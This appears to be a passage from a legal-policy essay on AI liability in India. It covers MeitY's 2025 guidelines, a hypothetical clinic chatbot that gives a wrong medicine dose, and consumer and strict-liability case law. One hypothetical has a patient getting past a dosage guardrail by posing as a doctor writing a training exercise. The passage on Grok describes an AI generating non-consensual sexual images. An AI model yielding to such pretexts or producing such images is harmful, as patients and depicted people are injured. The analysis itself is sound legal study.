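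MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are close to what Bal had asked for seven months earlier. They are soft law (Law School Policy Review, 2026), and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025). They also recommend graded liability, which would depend on a company's function, the level of risk and whether the company had exercised due diligence.

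The resemblance does not show that Bal influenced them. Many others had opposed the permission requirement in 2024, and grading rules by risk was already a common idea in AI policy.

The guidelines also propose a group of officials from several ministries to coordinate policy, a committee of experts, and a stronger AI Safety Institute. The Wire cites an objection that these bodies would have no independent legal mandate and no clear power to halt a harmful deployment. Bal's articles do not propose such a power either, so they offer no clear way to halt a dangerous system already in use before someone goes to court.

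The government has since told Parliament that whether a generative AI service gets safe harbour depends on its function. This fits Bal's preference for deciding case by case and would allow different answers for Grok and Perplexity on X.

On 11 June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new law for AI because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, was more cautious. He said existing laws had dealt with the first problems, but India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed, according to Rakesh Kumar (2026) in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

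On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, covering safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026) adds that he wanted a "techno-legal solution", one that combines law with technical safeguards. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that two weeks later he was still promising the paper in the coming weeks. On 6 December it was overdue, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). No draft bill appears to have been published, and Bal does not seem to have commented on the plan.

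Bal's articles do not oppose legislation as such. The article in ThePrint ends by calling for a "forward-looking legal architecture" that balances accountability with innovation. A law that set companies' duties according to risk could fit that description, but a general licensing requirement would repeat what Bal criticised in the March 2024 advisory.

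## Would Bal's approach compensate people who are harmed?

Bal's approach would probably compensate people injured by an AI system if they can show that a company was careless. It might give nothing to injured people who misused the system. Both points are inferences, because Bal's articles are about unlawful content, not injuries.

Suppose a clinic pays to use a software company's language model and builds a chatbot on it to answer patients' questions. The chatbot tells a patient to take a medicine four times a day instead of once. The patient does so and ends up in hospital, and a court values the injury at ₹10 lakh. The software company is the developer, the clinic is the deployer and the patient is the user.

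In one version, the patient asks how often to take the medicine. In another, the developer's model normally refers dosage questions to a pharmacist, but the clinic has switched off this guardrail because patients disliked waiting. In the last version, the guardrail is on, and the patient spends an evening getting around it by posing as a doctor writing a training exercise.

| Version | Who pays under negligence | Who pays under strict liability | Who pays on Bal's reasoning (inferred) |
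|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | The clinic, the developer or both, if the patient proves carelessness; otherwise nobody | The developer if the design was defective; the clinic if its service was faulty | The clinic and the developer, perhaps unless they had exercised due diligence |
| Clinic switched off the guardrail | The clinic; the developer too if it was careless, for example in giving no warning about the setting | The clinic; the developer too if the model was already defective | Mainly the clinic, which controlled the setting |
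| Patient defeated the guardrail | Probably nobody, unless the guardrail was carelessly weak | The developer if the weak guardrail was a design defect; otherwise probably nobody | Probably nobody, because of the safe harbour for misuse |

The choice between fault-based and strict liability matters most when the patient asked an ordinary question. Generative models give some wrong answers even after careful testing. If the patient received one of these, they would bear the whole ₹10 lakh loss under negligence law, even though the clinic and the developer chose to offer the chatbot. Under strict liability, a company would pay if the error counted as a defect or a faulty service. Since Bal seems to lean towards fault-based liability, the patient might well get nothing.

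If the clinic has switched off the guardrail, it would be liable under all three approaches. The developer would also have a partial defence under *Section 87 of The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (2019). Under that section, a manufacturer that sells a component and gives the buyer the necessary warnings is not liable for failing to warn the person injured by the finished product.

Bal's approach differs most from existing law when the patient has defeated the guardrail. Indian courts can reduce damages if the claimant was partly to blame. If a court found that the developer's guardrail was carelessly weak but put 30% of the blame on the patient, it would reduce the damages from ₹10 lakh to ₹7 lakh. Bal's safe harbour, if it applied, would reduce them to zero. In the other versions, a court could also reduce damages for the patient's share of the blame if, say, the patient had ignored the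 dose printed on the packet.

A reduction would deal with most of Bal's worry about "nuisance laws". A court could put 80% or 90% of the blame on someone who spent hours tricking a chatbot, and still make the developer pay something for a guardrail that was far too easy to defeat. A reduction would also be fairer to third parties than a safe harbour. If the user passed the wrong dose on to an unsuspecting relative, the relative would have done nothing to justify a reduction, but under a safe harbour could sue only the user.

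### Proving what went wrong

A screenshot would prove what the chatbot told the patient, but the patient would still have to show that the extra doses, not the illness, caused the hospital stay. In a negligence claim, the patient would also have to link the wrong answer to a careless act by the clinic or the developer.

In *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, a February 2026 report from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka point out that the Consumer Protection Act does not require developers or deployers to keep detailed operating records. The evidence the patient needs may therefore not exist. If it does, hiring an expert to interpret it could cost a large part of the ₹10 lakh.

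Carelessness by the clinic may be easier to prove. In *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?*, Jyotishi and Sawant argue that a chatbot that suggests medical doses needs much stronger safeguards than one that recommends films. They also argue that courts are likely to ask whether a human reviewed the chatbot's advice. A clinic that let the chatbot answer dosage questions unchecked would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Jyotishi and Sawant doubt that a disclaimer alone would protect it.

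Courts have sometimes eased the burden of proof in medical cases. In *Savita Garg v National Heart Institute* (2004), the Supreme Court required a hospital to show that it had taken due care of a patient who had died. In *Spring Meadows Hospital v Harjol Ahluwalia* (1998), it held a hospital liable after an unqualified nurse's injection left a child in a permanent vegetative state. Menon and colleagues warn against extending these rulings to AI, since courts might make the most visible company pay for somebody else's mistake. The clinic does face that risk, but unlike the patient, it chose the developer and can negotiate a contract that makes the developer reimburse it.

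An older rule of evidence would help less. In a 1976 bus accident case, the Supreme Court of India explained that a court may infer carelessness when the defendant managed the thing that caused the accident and such accidents do not ordinarily happen if those in charge take proper care. But a chatbot can give a wrong dose even when everyone has taken care, and here two companies manage different parts of it.

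Bal prefers ex-post review, which depends on courts being able to find out what happened. The articles do not propose a duty to keep or disclose records, so a patient with a good claim could still lose.

### Obstacles in consumer law

Under strict product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, but the rule applies only if the chatbot is a product. In *Tata Consultancy Services v State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), the Supreme Court treated packaged software as "goods". Menon and colleagues consider the ruling only persuasive here, since it interpreted a state sales tax law and the Consumer Protection Act defines goods and products separately. The clinic's chatbot is a harder case because nobody bought a copy of it. Mehrotra and Sharma, in *Addressing Product and Service Liability Concerns in Artificial Intelligence*, would amend the definition to include software, and note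 that companies often license cloud-based AI instead of selling it.

This question matters more for the developer than for the clinic. A patient can complain about a clinic's deficient service without calling anything a product. But section 39 of the Act then makes compensation depend on the clinic's negligence, so the patient would lose the main advantage of product liability.

The patient must also prove a defect, which the Act defines as a failure to meet a standard that a law or contract requires. Menon and colleagues give the example of an AI baby monitor that reacts to a reporter's voice on television and tells the baby to go to another room. If no law or contract required the maker to guard against background voices, the Act might not treat this as a defect. A wrong dose is a stronger case because a clinic's contract with its patients presumably implies that its advice will be reasonably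 safe, but the developer has no such contract with them.

The exclusion of free services would probably not defeat this claim. The patient pays the clinic for treatment, and the chatbot is arguably part of that treatment. Even a patient who paid nothing might qualify, because the Supreme Court held in *Indian Medical Association v V.P. Shantha* (1995) that the law covers patients treated for free at a hospital that charges others. Someone who asked a free general-purpose chatbot the same question would have a much weaker case.

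The exception for misuse in section 87 protects only sellers. If a patient defeats the guardrail, it would protect a company that merely resold the chatbot, but not the developer or the clinic as such. The section also does not specify who must have misused or altered the product, so a reseller might escape liability because the clinic switched off the guardrail, even though the patient had done nothing wrong.

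The commissions may also be unwilling to hear the case. In Kachwaha and Partners' *Product Liability In The AI Era* (2024), the lawyer Sumeet Kachwaha argues that they are meant for quick decisions on simple facts and are unlikely to accept any significant AI dispute, but he does not name the judgments he relies on. The Supreme Court has sent some complicated disputes to the civil courts, but it also held in *J.J. Merchant v Shrinath Chaturvedi* (2002) that consumer commissions can decide medical cases that need expert evidence. *Savita Garg* and *Spring Meadows* were consumer cases too. A commission could reasonably hear a claim about a plainly wrong dose, but might refuse one that depended on how the developer had trained its model.

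### Can courts impose strict liability without Parliament?

If a commission refused the case, the patient could go to a civil court. Kachwaha thinks a civil court could not apply strict liability, because only legislation can impose it. He relies on *Minu B. Mehta & Anr. Vs. Balkrishna Ramchandra Nayan & Anr* (1977), a motor accident case. Several High Courts had held that accident victims should receive compensation even if nobody had been negligent, but the Supreme Court of India disagreed, calling liability without negligence "opposed to the basic principles of law". Parliament later amended the Motor Vehicles Act to provide some compensation without proof of fault.

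Later rulings show that Kachwaha's claim is too broad. In *M.C. Mehta* (1987), the Supreme Court created absolute liability without a statute, and it did so with five judges, compared with the three who had decided *Minu B. Mehta*. In *Kaushnuma Begum v New India Assurance* (2001), a jeep burst a tyre, overturned and killed a pedestrian. The court awarded compensation under *Rylands v Fletcher* although nobody had proved negligence. A year later, in *M.P. Electricity Board v Shail Kumari*, it made an electricity board pay for the death of a man who had touched a live wire on a flooded road. The board blamed a stranger who had been stealing power from the line, but the court held that this was no excuse.

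The last case is awkward for Bal's safe harbour, since the board had to pay even though somebody else had tampered with its system. But electricity, moving vehicles and poisonous gas are all obviously dangerous. A court could decide that automated dosage advice is dangerous enough to be treated the same way, but no Indian court seems to have done so. Kachwaha is therefore probably right that, in practice, strict liability for most chatbots would need legislation.

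*Minu B. Mehta* also requires a vehicle owner who blames a mechanical defect to prove that the defect was hidden and that they took all reasonable care. If courts applied the same rule to AI, a clinic that blamed an unknown flaw in the model would have to show how it had tested and supervised the chatbot. This would help the patient even under fault-based liability.

### Two proposals from 2026

Kumar and colleagues, in a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, agree with Bal that responsibility for AI overlaps and that liability should be proportionate. They go further by applying consumer law to injuries, including self-harm encouraged by a chatbot. They also suggest that India could learn from the American doctrine of chain-of-distribution liability, under which everyone who helped bring a product to the consumer can be liable. The patient could then claim against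 both the developer and the clinic without first working out which one caused the error.

They are also more open than Bal to examining how companies design AI. They cite research that treats hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, as a result of design. They discuss a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health through addictive platforms. The jury awarded $6 million and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on Google, ThePrint reported. The verdict shows that a court can divide responsibility without a fixed formula, although they caution that Indian product liability works differently.

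Menon and colleagues are closer to Bal on the basis for liability. They propose matching liability to each party's control over the AI system, and say control could stand in for causation when the cause is hard to trace. A court would then ask who was best placed to prevent the wrong dose. In the ordinary version that might be the clinic, which could have had a pharmacist check the answers. Bal uses control mainly to explain why chatbots are neither publishers nor intermediaries, while the law firm's report proposes using it to decide who pays.

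The report also proposes remedies for the problems of proof that Bal leaves aside: disclosure of evidence, presumptions of causation, and special AI benches in existing courts with technical experts to advise the judges. It suggests that India study a safe harbour for developers whose systems independent experts have certified as safe before any harm occurs. Bal's safe harbour depends instead on what the user did. If certification gave complete immunity, the patient who asked an ordinary question could lose the claim against the developer. A presumption that the developer had taken care, which the patient could rebut, would be less harsh.

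India's securities regulator, SEBI, has adopted a simpler rule that makes the financial firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, even if another company supplied the tools. Menon and colleagues object that this ignores where the fault arose. But a similar rule for clinics would give the patient one obvious defendant, and the clinic could recover what it paid from the developer if their contract allowed it.

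Neither proposal settles how much each company should pay. Mehrotra and Sharma recommend joint and several liability, which would let the patient claim the whole sum from either company. This would make clear what Bal's "shared responsibility" means for victims.

The European Union has dealt with several of these obstacles in its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. The directive treats software and AI as products and imposes strict liability for defects, including those that arise as a system learns after its release. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A business that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, which might cover a clinic that switches off a guardrail. The EU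 withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims in February 2025.

### Grok's images in January 2026

Bal's reasoning faced a real test when Grok generated sexually explicit images of women and children without consent. Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026) reports that X acknowledged lapses, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts after the ministry's notice. X also argued that users' prompts had caused most of the objectionable content. The ministry called X's reply inadequate and asked what safeguards Grok itself had, the Supreme Court Observer reported.

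Policy Circle's *Grok episode* blames weak enforcement. It argues that Indian law already prohibited the images, that X did not seriously apply its guardrails, and that audits, penalties and the loss of safe harbour would work better than a new statute. Two lawyers from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, instead see a gap in the law. In Tech Policy Press, they point out that MeitY could act only because Grok was part of a social media platform. A standalone image generator might not be an intermediary, and no Indian law clearly requires developers to test such tools or build in safeguards before release.

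Both sides are partly right. X's removals show that the ministry could get results with existing rules, but those rules might not have reached a standalone service. Neither argument is about compensation, and victims get no money when an image is removed. The Consumer Protection Act would be little help, since most victims had not hired the service. They would probably have to sue for a wrong such as defamation or breach of privacy.

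Bal's idea of control fits the episode well, because X and xAI decided what Grok could generate and made it available on a platform where the images could spread quickly. Bal's emphasis on users fits too, since the people who asked for the images could share the liability. But this does not make X's defence a good one, because Grok had a "spicy mode" and users who simply asked for an image had not defeated any guardrail. Bal's proposed safe harbour should therefore not cover their requests.

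Bal's argument about context hardly applies to such images. Bal does not appear to have commented publicly on the episode.
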